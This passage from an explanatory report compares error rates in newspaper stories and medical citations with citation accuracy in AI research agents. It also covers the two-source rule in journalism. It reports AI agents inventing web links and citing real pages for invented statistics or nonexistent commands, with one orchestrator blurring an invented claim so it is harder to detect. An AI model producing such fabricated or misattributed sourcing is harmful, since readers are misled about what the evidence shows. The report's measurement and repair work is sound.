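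Comparing stories with official records avoids relying on either side, but much of what newspapers print has no official record. A small Irish study from 2009, which Porlezza and colleagues describe, came closer to an independent test. Its researchers surveyed sources and also checked 54 newspaper items themselves, finding at least one error in 29 of them, or 54 per cent. Sources elsewhere report a similar rate, so the one-in-two figure doesn't seem to come merely from touchy sources. Only 3.4 per cent of the Irish sources who replied to the survey rated the errors they had found as serious or very serious.

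The surveys also miss errors, since sources can judge only the parts of a story they know about. A ferry passenger quoted in an article about the regulator's case could correct her age and job but would not know whether the closing date was right.

Even a minor error, such as a wrong job title, is enough to put a story among the half that contain one, so a rate per claim is more useful for comparison with AI systems. In a follow-up study of ten newspapers, Maier accepted the sources' judgement of what was wrong. According to Slate, about 69 per cent of 3,600 sources replied, and they listed 2,615 factual errors, or about one per story. If a story makes 30 claims (an assumption, since nobody counted them), about 3.5 per cent of its claims were wrong. At the same rate, a research report with 300 claims would have ten or eleven errors.

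The reporter had missed these errors, and usually other people had too. Porlezza and colleagues note that American newspapers traditionally have at least two full-time editors go over a story. Most papers had no separate checker, so the surveys show roughly what errors remain when stories are edited but not separately checked.

### What reporters check

Ivor Shapiro and three fellow researchers asked 28 Canadian journalists how they had verified particular stories. Half of the journalists had recently won an award for the story they discussed. The researchers picked the others semi-randomly from journalists who had written stories of similar length. All 28 took accuracy seriously, and some brought indexed binders of source material, but the journalism institute Poynter (2013), reporting on the study, emphasizes how much their methods varied.

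Almost all the journalists Shapiro and colleagues studied asked people to spell their own names. Beyond that, they had no common standard. Some recorded and transcribed every interview, and others rarely used a recorder. Some compared quotes with the recording only if it was hard to hear or if they feared a libel suit. They seldom verified what people said about their own past, because they thought it unnecessary or saw no practical way to do it. They confirmed some statements through several sources and printed others on one person's word, sometimes without naming the person. Shapiro and colleagues conclude that journalists check small facts that are easy to check, but often don't check larger, vaguer claims unless those claims are defamatory.

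The researchers relied on what the journalists remembered and chose to tell them. People seldom exaggerate their own carelessness, so ordinary practice may be less careful than the journalists described. Still, their account fits the error surveys fairly well. Only 3.4 per cent of the American stories had a wrong name, while 21 per cent had a misquotation. This is weak evidence that checking names works, because a story contains many more quoted words than names, and a source can dispute a quotation more easily than a name.

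Reporters can't check everything they print. Godler and Reich (2017), in *Journalistic evidence*, reconstructed the work behind 847 items from Israeli newspapers, radio, television and websites. They argue that reporters don't passively accept second-hand information, but look for evidence that their sources have evidence. For example, a reporter who can't read a regulator's decision on a ferry company might ask whether the company's spokesman has read it. This is a sensible way to choose between sources, but it doesn't confirm what the decision says, because a spokesman who has read it can still summarize it badly.

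Barnoy and Reich (2019), in *The When, Why, How and So-What of Verifications*, compared news items that reporters had verified with items that they hadn't. Whether reporters verified an item depended mainly on what might go wrong if it was false and what they might gain by digging further. Much of the verification was shallow and aimed at getting technical details right. More ambitious verification, such as investigating a matter or bringing out a conflict between accounts, was rare. Reporters relied on their sources unless they had a reason not to, such as a document or belief that conflicted with what the source said.

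Trusting sources by default saves an enormous amount of work, and newspapers couldn't publish without it. It fails when a false statement raises no suspicion. Suppose the ferry company's press officer tells a reporter that the regulator has closed its investigation. The statement is plausible, it comes from someone who should know, and nothing in the reporter's notes contradicts it. The reporter checks the spelling of the press officer's name but not the statement itself, and prints that the investigation is over. A magazine checker would call the regulator even though nothing seemed wrong.

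### What a separate checker adds

The most detailed count of what checkers find comes from Der Spiegel, a German news weekly with experienced writers and about 70 fact-checkers. Netzwerk Recherche's *Fact-Checking*, the proceedings of a 2010 German conference, gives the results of a 2008 University of Hamburg thesis that examined a single issue. The checkers proposed more than 1,150 changes in response to more than 550 errors and 400 inaccuracies. They considered over 85 per cent of the changes relevant. The articles' journalists rejected only one in eight, so about 1,000 changes went into the issue.

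The New Yorker has only anecdotes of this kind. Helfand's own draft contained 79 errors. He mentions several misspelled proper nouns, including "Columbia" for the country, and a meeting between a checker and Israel's deputy prime minister that seems never to have taken place. A spelling error and an invented event each count as one, so the total is a poor measure of how much harm the checker prevented.

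Such counts show that checkers find many errors in drafts. They don't show the detection rate, the share of real errors that a check flags, because nobody counted the errors that the checkers missed. The checkers of that issue of Der Spiegel caught 550 errors, which would be 92 per cent of the total if they missed 50, but only half if they missed 550. Printed corrections can't be used to work out how many errors were missed, because publications correct only a small share of them. In Maier's follow-up study, fewer than 2 per cent of the flawed stories were corrected.

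Writers may also draft differently when they know a checker will review their work. Bertram Weiß, who helped plan the conference, lists as an open question whether checking creates a moral hazard, in which writers grow careless because they expect someone else to catch their mistakes. If so, some of the errors that checkers find would not have been made without checking. His other open questions are whether checking introduces errors of its own and what happens to the content of a publication that gives it up.

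People who have checked facts for a living are more cautious about the work than its reputation suggests. Sarah Smith was a checker at The New Yorker, wrote a handbook for checkers and later ran the research department of the New York Times Magazine. She told a conference that no firm line of accuracy separates checked stories from unchecked ones, because in any normal editing process several people read a story sceptically and draw on their own knowledge. She then described a series of disasters that checkers had missed. For Janet Malcolm's profile of Jeffrey Masson, the checker talked to Masson at length about his life but apparently never raised the disputed quotes, because the procedure didn't include going over quotes with the speaker. Malcolm's editor, who was her husband, was satisfied that she had notes to support the quotes and didn't ask to see the notes. Smith said each disaster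 led to a slightly better procedure, but the next one was usually something nobody had anticipated.

Publishers also have reasons to pay for checking besides reducing errors. Axel Pult, deputy head of the fact-checking department at Der Spiegel, said in Columbia Journalism Review's *Inside the World's Largest Fact Checking Operation* (2010) that one purpose of such a large and expensive operation is to build a special relationship with readers. He added that the magazine could afford it because it had made good money for many years. A publisher's willingness to pay is therefore poor evidence of how many errors checking removes.

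Comparisons between publications don't settle what checking adds either. In an interview with Poynter (2012), Porlezza said that most European newsrooms lack a second layer of editing and that, after layoffs of proofreaders, journalists have to check their own articles. Swiss papers had a factual error in 60 per cent of stories and American papers in 48 per cent. Extra editing could explain the gap, but stricter Swiss readers could equally explain it, and editing isn't the same as fact-checking. Burriss surveyed the accuracy of news magazines in 1985, according to Porlezza and colleagues, but magazines and newspapers differ in their deadlines, writers and subjects as well as in whether they have checkers.

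Maier comes closest to making a direct causal claim. In Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*, he writes that research shows error rates fall markedly when reporters recheck their work sentence by sentence and when newsrooms hold reporters and editors accountable for mistakes. He doesn't name the research, and he is describing reporters who recheck their own stories.

A proper test of checking would give a random half of finished drafts to checkers, then have outsiders count the errors in all the final versions without knowing which had been checked. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Checkers clearly remove errors, and a thousand accepted changes presumably make an issue more accurate, but nobody has measured how much more accurate the published versions are, or how much of that improvement would remain if a magazine checked only names, dates and quotations. Der Spiegel already has to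 do something like this online, where its checkers may have only about 30 minutes before an article appears. According to Digiday's *Inside Spiegel's 70-person fact-checking team*, they then concentrate on dates, names, quotations and the trustworthiness of the sources.

### Citation errors in medical papers

News stories seldom cite a source for every claim, so scholarly papers are a better comparison for cited reports written by AI. Medical researchers have studied their own citations since the 1980s. They call any use of a source to support a claim a "quotation", even if it doesn't repeat the source's words. They count a quotation error when the source doesn't support the claim, but not when an author's name is misspelled or a page number is wrong.

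Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 such studies covering about 32,000 quotations. They estimate that 16.9 per cent of quotations, or about one in six, are wrong (95 per cent confidence interval 14.1 to 20.0). About half of the errors are major, meaning that the claim seriously misrepresents the source. In one early example, a paper stated that people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, have an intact immediate memory span, and cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome. A minor error leaves the claim largely accurate, as when a paper referred to "42 patients" but the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

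Ten years earlier, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) had put the total at 25.4 per cent. The difference comes from how quotations were counted, not from authors becoming more careful. Papers cite each reference 1.56 times on average, but many of the original studies reported only how many references they had examined. If a study finds 25 errors among 100 references, the error rate appears to be 25 per cent, but those references may account for 156 quotations, which would make the rate 16 per cent. In the newer analysis, Baethge and Jergas estimated the number of quotations where a study hadn't reported it. Applying the same method to the 28 older studies lowered the 2015 figure to 17.0 per cent. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) had taken a similar approach to the denominator.

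The error rate showed no trend across papers published from 1984 to 2022. It was only slightly lower in more prestigious journals, and most of the papers had passed peer review. Individual studies vary so much that a new one could plausibly find an error rate anywhere from 5 to 46 per cent. Raters agreed reasonably well in the seven studies that reported agreement, with an average of 0.73, where 1 is perfect.

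Medical authors' citation precision is about 83 per cent, or about 92 per cent if only major errors count. An AI system whose citations fail one time in six is therefore no worse than the average medical paper on this measure, as long as both counts define failure the same way, but the definitions often differ. Many medical studies count it as an error to cite a review article for a finding that the review took from another source, and such second-hand citations make up about 5 per cent of quotations. Most of them would pass a check limited to whether the cited page supports the claim, so medical authors would probably score somewhat above 83 per cent on that kind of check.

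Citation recall has no such human baseline. None of the 46 studies counted the places where an author should have cited something and didn't.

In an earlier study of psychiatry papers, Baethge judged 21 per cent of the wrong quotations to be highly important to the paper's message, 74 per cent to be of intermediate importance and only 5 per cent to be negligible. Many of the errors probably have ordinary causes, such as time pressure, a misunderstood source, or a sentence that was revised without updating its reference. Baethge and Jergas's first advice to authors is to read the paper they are citing.

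## Checking AI-written claims against their sources

Software can check every citation in a report the way Baethge and Jergas ask authors to, by opening the cited page and comparing it with the sentence that cites it. The approach goes back to a few systems from 2022 to 2024. RARR looked for evidence about a model's answer and rewrote the parts that the evidence contradicted. FActScore split biographies into small facts and counted how many of them Wikipedia supported, and SAFE looked up each fact with Google Search. Many current checkers check only whether the cited page supports the claim.

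### The steps of an automated check

The checker first splits the text into claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) does this without a language model, using a parser that cuts a report into sentences and finds the links. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the parser also attaches that citation to the uncited sentences before it. Haque and colleagues instead use a language model to extract the claims, which can separate several claims in one sentence. Each extracted claim has to make sense by itself. For example, the next step can't use "It closed the part about prices" unless the checker replaces "it" with "the regulator".

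Next, the checker decides which claims need a source. Hirsch and colleagues give a language model a list of exceptions: introductions to a later passage, transitions, summaries, and inferences from earlier sentences. Without these exceptions, a report would fail for leaving "The next part covers refunds" uncited. But an overstated conclusion also looks like an inference from earlier sentences, so the checker may exempt it without testing whether it is supported.

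The checker then confirms that the source exists, either by looking for its address in the system's log of visited pages or by requesting the page from the web. If the source exists, the checker fetches the text. A fresh download may differ from what the agent read, because pages change and some websites block automated visitors. Hirsch and colleagues avoid this by using the copies saved in the log. Borel similarly tells writers to save web pages as PDFs.

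A language model, which researchers call the judge, now compares the claim with the text. In Hirsch and colleagues' method, the judge must copy the supporting passages word for word. Ordinary software checks that these passages appear in the text, and a second prompt is used to check whether together they support the whole claim. If either check fails, the judge gets an explanation of what went wrong and tries again, up to five times. This prevents the judge from approving a claim based on a quotation it made up.

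When a claim fails, the system can find a better source, narrow the wording or cut the claim, as a magazine can. A rewritten sentence needs a new check because the revision may add an error. Cutting every claim that fails would also remove true ones whose sources the checker couldn't read. In the investment reports that Haque and colleagues examined, between 3 and 13 per cent of claims had links that were inaccessible, too general or constantly changing.

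### Recall and precision for ten claims

Suppose that a research agent writes a short report on the ferry case with ten claims:

| | Claim | Cited source | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The regulator opened its case in June 2024 | Opening announcement | Yes |
| 2 | It closed the part about prices on 3 March 2025 | Closing notice | Yes |
| 3 | The part about refunds continues | Closing notice | Yes |
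| 4 | The company runs 14 ferries | Company's fleet page; newspaper item | The fleet page does, but the newspaper item doesn't mention the fleet |
| 5 | The part about prices lasted nine months | Opening announcement; closing notice | Only together, since each gives one of the two dates |
| 6 | The company carries two million passengers a year | Closing notice | No |
| 7 | Its main rival faces no investigation | None | No source |
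| 8 | The regulator fined the company in 2019 | "Penalty Notice 97" | No such notice exists |
| 9 | The case has two parts, described below | None | Needs no source |
| 10 | So one part of the case is still open | None | Needs no source, because it follows from claim 3 |

Eight claims need a citation, and the cited sources support five of them:

**Citation recall = supported claims ÷ claims that need a citation = 5 ÷ 8 = 62.5 per cent**

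The report gives nine citations. Six of them count as good: one each for claims 1 to 4, and both for claim 5.

**Citation precision = supporting citations ÷ all citations = 6 ÷ 9 = 67 per cent**

Small changes in the rules have a large effect on these figures, even though the report stays the same. If the judge considers each citation separately, neither citation for claim 5 is enough and precision drops to 4 out of 9, or 44 per cent. If the checker ignores links that don't open, the invented notice isn't counted and precision rises to 6 out of 8, or 75 per cent. Published measurements use different rules, so differences of this size between them may mean very little.

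### Invented and dead links

In 2023 a court sanctioned a New York lawyer whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. Web search was supposed to prevent this, because a system that retrieves a page has a real address to copy. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether it has, by checking the links in answers from ten commercial systems with web access. The systems answered questions from DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research questions in English and Chinese.

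They requested every address. When one didn't open, they looked it up in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, the page had existed and gone offline. If it had none, they classed the address as invented. Six of the ten systems show the range:

| System | Links that don't open | Probably invented | Went offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
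| OpenAI Deep Research | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0% |

The archive is incomplete, so some "invented" links were probably real pages that nobody had saved. The systems are also old, and newer ones may do better. Still, the two right-hand columns give some evidence of how each system works. An agent that copies addresses from search results will sometimes copy one that has since gone offline, but every dead address from four OpenAI models was missing from the archive, which suggests that they composed addresses instead of copying them. Rao and colleagues say they can't confirm this without seeing inside the systems.

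Overall, 10.7 per cent of the research agents' links were probably invented, compared with 4.8 per cent for the models that only ran a search. Most of that gap came from Gemini's agent, which gave 113 links per question. OpenAI's agent gave 41 and invented few of them, so research agents don't necessarily have this problem.

The share of broken links also varied by subject. In a second test, which used questions from experts in 32 fields, 4.0 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links in mathematics failed to open, compared with 17.4 per cent in healthcare.

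Rao and colleagues also built urlhealth, a repair tool with only 83 lines of code. It requests an address, checks the archive if the page is missing, and labels the link as live, dead, probably invented or unknown. Three models used it while answering 435 of the expert questions, so they could replace bad links before finishing. The share of broken links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

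The improvement is real but probably somewhat smaller than these figures suggest. The same paper's more detailed breakdown classes 2.4 per cent of GPT-5.1's links as dead or probably invented. The tool couldn't classify another 20 per cent, mostly because websites blocked it or returned unclear responses. When the researchers opened a sample of such links from all three models in a real browser, 11 per cent were dead. If that rate applies to GPT-5.1, it would add about two more bad links per hundred.

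The tool also needs a model that acts on its results. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged, in some cases for 14 rounds.

More importantly, urlhealth checks only that a page exists. If a model replaces an invented notice with a live page about ferries, the link passes even if the page doesn't support the claim. Systems could prevent most invented links more simply by letting the writing agent cite only pages they have opened, which Rao and colleagues recommend as a next step. This would rule out "Penalty Notice 97", but the agent could still cite the closing notice for a passenger figure that the notice doesn't contain.

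### Working links that don't support the claim

Unsupported claims with working links are much more common. Onweller and colleagues, at the accounting firm PwC, gave 14 models a web search tool and had them write cited reports. Like Leung and colleagues, they checked whether each citation's link opened, whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim.

For each of the 11 proprietary models, at least 94 per cent of links opened and at least 80 per cent of pages were relevant. The share of citations that passed the third test, whether the page supports the claim, ranged from 39 per cent for GPT-5 Mini to 77 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models weren't always better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54 per cent, and GPT-5.4 scored 48 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.2. A reader who clicks a few links and finds working pages on the right subject has therefore learned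 little about whether those pages support the claims.

Three of the study's rules lower the scores. The judge considers each citation separately, so claim 5 in the ferry report would fail twice. A citation at the end of a paragraph has to support every uncited sentence before it, even if the writer meant it for only the last one. When the judge is uncertain, the citation fails. The best model's 77 per cent is therefore not clearly worse than medical authors' 83 per cent.

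Onweller and colleagues also varied the number of tool calls an agent could make. With a limit of two calls, about 80 per cent of the citations in reports by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 passed the support test. With a limit of 150, Claude's share fell to 58 per cent and GPT-5.4's to 17 per cent, while the scores for links and relevance stayed above 92 per cent throughout. The researchers attribute the drop to information overload, in which the model has so many passages that it mixes up which passage contained which information.

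That is plausible, but a longer search also changes the report. After two searches, an agent may write a few simple claims that come straight from the first page. After 150, it can write detailed comparisons, which are harder to support with a single citation. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to have agents write the same claims from small and large sets of pages. Either way, more searching alone doesn't make citations more reliable.

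Haque and colleagues used a different design and found higher rates of support. They had four commercial research agents write investment reports on large American companies, extracted about 19 to 27 claims from each report, and compared every claim with its cited page. The pages supported 86 per cent of the claims from OpenAI's agent, 76 per cent from Perplexity's, 70 per cent from Gemini's and 53 per cent from Grok's. All four agents did worse on numeric claims than on descriptive ones (74 against 89 per cent for Perplexity's). A number is harder to interpret generously than a description, and a financial page may contain dozens of similar figures.

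### AI answers about the news

Journalists have also checked AI answers by hand. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on one of the largest such studies, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages, asking common news questions such as "Can Trump run for a third term?" Journalists reviewed about 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written them, according to the German broadcaster DW (2025).

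According to the EBU (2025), 45 per cent of the AI assistants' answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31 per cent of answers, while 20 per cent had major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information. Gemini had significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, largely because of its sourcing. A companion toolkit from the EBU and BBC lists common sourcing errors, which include inventing links, making false statements about whether a source is available, and crediting syndicated stories to the wrong outlet.

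Like the newspaper surveys, these percentages don't give a rate per claim. If each answer makes ten claims and each claim has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, about 40 per cent of answers will contain an error.

An earlier BBC study found significant problems in more than half of answers. The EBU and BBC report some improvement since then but warn that the results aren't directly comparable, because the first study involved only one broadcaster. In July 2026 the trade publication Advanced Television was still quoting the 2025 figures in *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

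*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from a separate series of tests by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact. Full Fact's staff asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers by hand. Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots named their sources inconsistently, presented outdated information as current, and sometimes described a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. The last error omits a qualification, like reporting that the whole ferry investigation had closed.

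### Which agent made the error

Developers can't tell what to fix from a finished report's low score. The searcher may have misread a page, the researcher may have dropped a link, or the orchestrator may have invented a figure. Hirsch and colleagues therefore examined the logs of three open-source research agents: AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. They gave each system 20 questions from DeepResearch Bench and took up to ten sentences per question from each sub-agent.

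They tested each sentence against the material that its writer had received, treating that material as correct. If the material didn't fully support the sentence, they recorded a hallucination. If it did, they removed all the passages that had no citation and tested the sentence again. Finally, they kept only passages from the sources that the sentence itself cited, and tested once more. The point at which support disappears shows which of four errors the agent made:

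| Error | What the agent did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Wrote something that its material doesn't fully support | An orchestrator credited a study of Japanese consumers with findings that weren't in its notes |
| Uncited input reliance | Used material that had no citation | An orchestrator took a statement about financial models from a note without a source |
| Uncited output | Dropped the citation | A researcher's note cited Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 letter to shareholders, but the orchestrator's sentence cited nothing |
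| Insufficient citations | Kept only some of the sources it needed | A researcher cited PwC's announcement of a $1 billion investment but added a percentage from other documents |

The Japanese example shows that a hallucination in this sense isn't necessarily false. Some of the added findings did appear on the cited page, so a reader who opened the link would find some support for the sentence. But the system wrote it without that evidence, because the findings weren't in the notes the orchestrator had received. The study may have been in the model's training data.

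The error rates depended heavily on whether an agent worked from one page or combined several:

| Task | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy passages from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | |
| Summarize one page | | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summarize all the pages from one search | 62.0% | | |
| Write research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Draft the report | | 61.6% | |
| Assemble the final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

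Part of this contrast comes from the method, because an agent that works on one page can hardly cite the wrong source. But hallucinations made up 92 per cent of the errors in MS-Agent's research notes and 79 per cent in AI-Q's, so most of the gap would remain if citation errors didn't count.

Weaker models don't fully explain it either. MS-Agent used GPT-5 nano for its nearly perfect page summaries and a larger model, GPT-5 mini, for the notes that failed almost half the time. But model quality does matter when the task is the same. TrajectoryKit's small open model made errors in 14.9 per cent of its page summaries.

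Many errors in the notes never reach a reader, because the final report uses only some of the notes. Hirsch and colleagues therefore traced back each sentence that failed in the finished reports. They first checked whether the orchestrator's sentence matched the material it had been given. If it did, they checked the agent that had supplied that material, and so on until they found an error or reached the original page.

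In AI-Q, 84.7 per cent of the errors in the final reports came from the orchestrator, 14.8 per cent from the researcher and 0.4 per cent from the searcher. About 70 per cent of the orchestrator's errors involved citations, and the rest were hallucinations. In MS-Agent, 52.6 per cent of the errors came from the orchestrator and the rest from the reporter.

AI-Q's researcher made errors in 71 per cent of its sentences, but few of the final errors were traced to it. The orchestrator may have left out many of the bad notes. The tracing rule also undercounts errors by earlier agents, because it works backwards and stops at the first error it finds. If the researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the rule attributes the error only to the orchestrator. A perfect orchestrator might therefore remove fewer than the 84.7 per cent of errors attributed to the orchestrator,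 since some of those sentences could still fail because of an earlier mistake.

In one of the cases that Hirsch and colleagues traced, rewriting made an error harder to find. A researcher agent invented a procedure for scheduling Google's cloud computers, including commands that don't exist, and cited Google's real documentation. The orchestrator shortened this to a vague statement that the service could follow a schedule and kept the link. This removed the commands, which a reader could have tried and found not to work.

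TrajectoryKit failed in a different way, because its orchestrator repeatedly cited real pages for precise but invented statistics. Only 7.1 per cent of its sentences that needed a citation had adequate support, compared with 58.7 per cent for AI-Q and 28.5 per cent for MS-Agent. Yet it scored about as well as MS-Agent on a standard measure of report quality, so that measure is a poor guide to whether sources support a report's claims.

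This kind of tracing requires a record of what every agent received and wrote, which outsiders often can't get. Ding and colleagues found that 83 per cent of the 24 autonomous research systems they examined release their code, but only 38 per cent release the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

### Two small repairs

Hirsch and colleagues then tested two changes to AI-Q separately on 50 questions. In the first, they replaced the researcher's notes to the orchestrator with the original passages from the pages the notes cited. In the second, they kept the notes and added one instruction to the orchestrator's prompt: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations."

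| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% (± 3.9) | 87.6% (± 3.0) |
| Passages instead of notes | 69.7% (± 4.1) | 94.1% (± 2.0) |
| Added instruction | 69.6% (± 3.2) | 91.0% (± 2.3) |

Each change raised recall by about five percentage points and left report quality almost unchanged. The figures in brackets are standard errors, which measure how much a result would typically vary with a different set of questions. They are three to four points, so a gain of five could be partly or entirely luck. It is encouraging that both changes improved both measures, but it would take more questions to be sure. Nobody has reported what happens when AI-Q uses both changes together.

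Telling the orchestrator to cite everything cut sentences that had lost their citation from 48 to 13 per cent of its errors. Citation errors of all kinds fell only from 70 to 60 per cent, so other citation errors must have made up a larger share. With this instruction, the orchestrator presumably attaches sources more often, including some that support only half the sentence.

### How reliable is the automated judge?

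All the automated results depend on a language model's judgement. Hirsch and colleagues tested the model they used, GPT-5 mini, on 50 sentences from AI-Q. Two graduate students independently sorted each sentence into six categories: the four error types, correct, and no citation needed. A third settled their disagreements. The task took about ten minutes per sentence.

The judge chose the same category as the people for 76 per cent of the 50 sentences. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be from about 63 to 86 per cent. Some of the mismatches may be harmless for a system that only needs to flag wrong sentences, because the judge and the people could agree that a sentence was wrong but disagree about why.

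People don't agree perfectly on this task either. Corrected for chance, the two students' agreement with each other was 0.71, and the judge's agreement with the final human answers was somewhat lower, at 0.62. Some of the disagreement comes from the sentences themselves, since reasonable readers can differ on whether "dropped its case" fairly describes a notice that says "closed".

Agreement is also a poor measure of how useful a judge is. Suppose that 10 of 100 claims are unsupported. A judge that approves everything agrees with people 90 per cent of the time but catches none of them. Another judge catches eight of the ten unsupported claims and wrongly flags nine of the 90 supported ones. It agrees with people slightly less often, 89 per cent of the time, but is far more useful, with a detection rate of 80 per cent and a false alarm rate of 10 per cent. More than half of the claims it flags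 are still supported. Developers need both rates to decide what to do with a flagged claim, and Hirsch and colleagues report neither. Onweller and colleagues say only that they adjusted their judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand.

The choice of model as a judge makes a large difference. When Haque and colleagues compared possible judges with financial experts, GPT-5 agreed with the experts 80 per cent of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 54 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 31 per cent. The models were grading the quality of whole reports, which is more subjective than checking whether a source supports a claim, but a developer who chose a judge without testing it could have picked any of the three.

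Some errors get through because of the judge's instructions. The prompt that Hirsch and colleagues adapted from earlier work defines a statement as fully supported if the documents support most of its information, and as partially supported if they support more than half, with a small part missing or contradicted. A sentence with one wrong detail among several correct ones fits both definitions. An example is "After nine months, the competition regulator closed its investigation of the ferry company on 3 March 2025," where the length, regulator, company and date are correct but half of the investigation is still open. A magazine checker would treat that as a serious error. A stricter prompt could tell the judge to require support for every detail and to check separately whether the sentence omits a limitation stated in the source.

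Other errors occur because the judge never sees the relevant text. Hirsch and colleagues leave out tables, where a research report may put many of its numbers. Onweller and colleagues show the judge of relevance only the first 5,000 characters of a page. A support judge with the same limit would wrongly reject any claim whose evidence came later, however good the model was. Judges may also overlook the same errors as the models they check. GPT-5 mini, for example, both wrote and judged MS-Agent's notes.

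### Keeping the passage with the claim

When an agent hands over only a summary and a link, the next agent can't tell whether the summary is accurate. If it repeats a false claim and copies the link, both will still look fine. The New Yorker's checkers had a similar problem with interviews until Masson's lawsuit led the magazine to make writers hand over their notes. A research agent can do the equivalent by passing on the exact words from the page, and the page's address, with every claim.

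In the ferry case, the searcher would pass on the claim that the regulator had closed the part about prices, the sentence from the notice that supports it, and the notice's address. The searcher should also include the next sentence, about refunds, because copied passages can lose necessary context. This happened to 4 to 6 per cent of them in the systems that Hirsch and colleagues tested, although they were among the most reliable material. Each later agent would add its own wording without deleting the passage, so the final check could compare the printed sentence with the regulator's words rather than with a summary.

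The first repair to AI-Q supports this design. Replacing notes with passages produced the largest gain in precision, from 87.6 to 94.1 per cent. It did not lower report quality, even though the orchestrator was writing from raw extracts instead of organized notes.

But storing the passages doesn't guarantee accurate citations. *VeriTrace* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves each quotation word for word with its address and gives both to the agent that writes the text. No language model can alter the saved records. The system's citation accuracy on DeepResearch Bench was 68 per cent with one set of models and 73 per cent with another. Several systems did better, including Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research and the open-source WebWeaver, both at 78 per cent. The systems ran on different models, so the comparison doesn't show that saving quotations reduces accuracy.

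VeriTrace's order of work may be part of the reason. Before the writer starts, a planning agent decides what each section will argue. It reads summaries of the findings and an index that lists which question each saved record answers, then assigns two to five records to each point. Only the writer receives the quotations, and its job is to express the points already chosen, not to decide whether the quotations justify them. Zhao and colleagues didn't test this explanation. If it is right, the planner should also read the quotations before settling on a point, and a separate check should compare the finished sentence with them.

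Magazines do both. The writer works from the notes, and the checker then compares the same notes with the final wording. An agent that has the source passage but never compares it with the sentence it wrote is skipping the checker's step.

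## The two-source rule and the problem of independence

Support checks can't catch an error in the source itself, such as the newspaper's misprinted date in the ferry case. Journalists guard against such errors through corroboration. The best-known version is the two-source rule, under which they don't publish a sensitive claim until a second source has confirmed it. The rule helps only if the second source would not have made the same mistake.

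### From Watergate to today's policies

The Washington Post made the rule famous. In June 1972 police arrested five men for breaking into the Democratic Party's headquarters in the Watergate building. Over the next two years the Post's Bob Woodward and Carl Bernstein helped connect the break-in to President Nixon's re-election campaign and the White House. Many of the people they interviewed feared for their jobs and would talk only anonymously. According to Checkology's *Watergate and “Woodstein”*, the reporters had an "unwritten rule" to find at least two sources for any information about a possible crime. Time's *Woodstein Meets Deep Throat* says they did this for every new fact.

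As executive editor of CBC News in Canada, Esther Enkin wrote that it is a stretch to ask readers to believe something because an unnamed person said it, so the reporter needs other support, preferably from someone willing to be named.

News organizations still follow the rule, but few state it as an absolute. The Associated Press, in its *Statement of News Values and Principles* (2024), "routinely seeks and requires more than one source" for anonymous material and tells staff to hold a story while they look for another source. It makes a rare exception for an authoritative figure whose information is so detailed that there is no question of its accuracy. A shorter AP guide, *When is it OK to use anonymous sources?*, specifies that the sources should be independent. Reuters' *Standards & Values* is looser. It says "Two or more sources are better than one" but allows a story based on a single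 anonymous source in exceptional cases, if the source is trusted and has direct knowledge and the story receives special authorization. PBS, the American public broadcaster, asks for at least two authoritative, independent sources as a general rule.

The older BBC guidance *Sourcing Text and Pictures*, which became evidence in the Leveson Inquiry into the British press, shows how editors applied the rule under time pressure. Its basic rule is two independent sources, but it accepts a single source if it is a BBC correspondent or an Associated Press report of a White House statement. It also notes that a Reuters correspondent may be the BBC's own local freelancer. An editor who knows this can trust the Reuters report more and avoid counting it and the freelancer's copy as two sources when one person wrote both.

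About one in four newspapers that answered a 2005 survey avoided the problem by refusing anonymous sources altogether, according to the Associated Press' *Many newspapers never permit use of anonymous sources* (2005). One editor said his paper's rules would have excluded Deep Throat, Woodward's most famous source.

### How four confirmations failed

On 25 October 1972 the Post reported that Hugh Sloan, a former treasurer of Nixon's campaign, had told a grand jury that H. R. Haldeman had access to a secret campaign fund. Haldeman was the president's chief of staff and the most important person the paper had yet accused. The report was right that Haldeman was involved with the fund, but Sloan had not said so to the grand jury.

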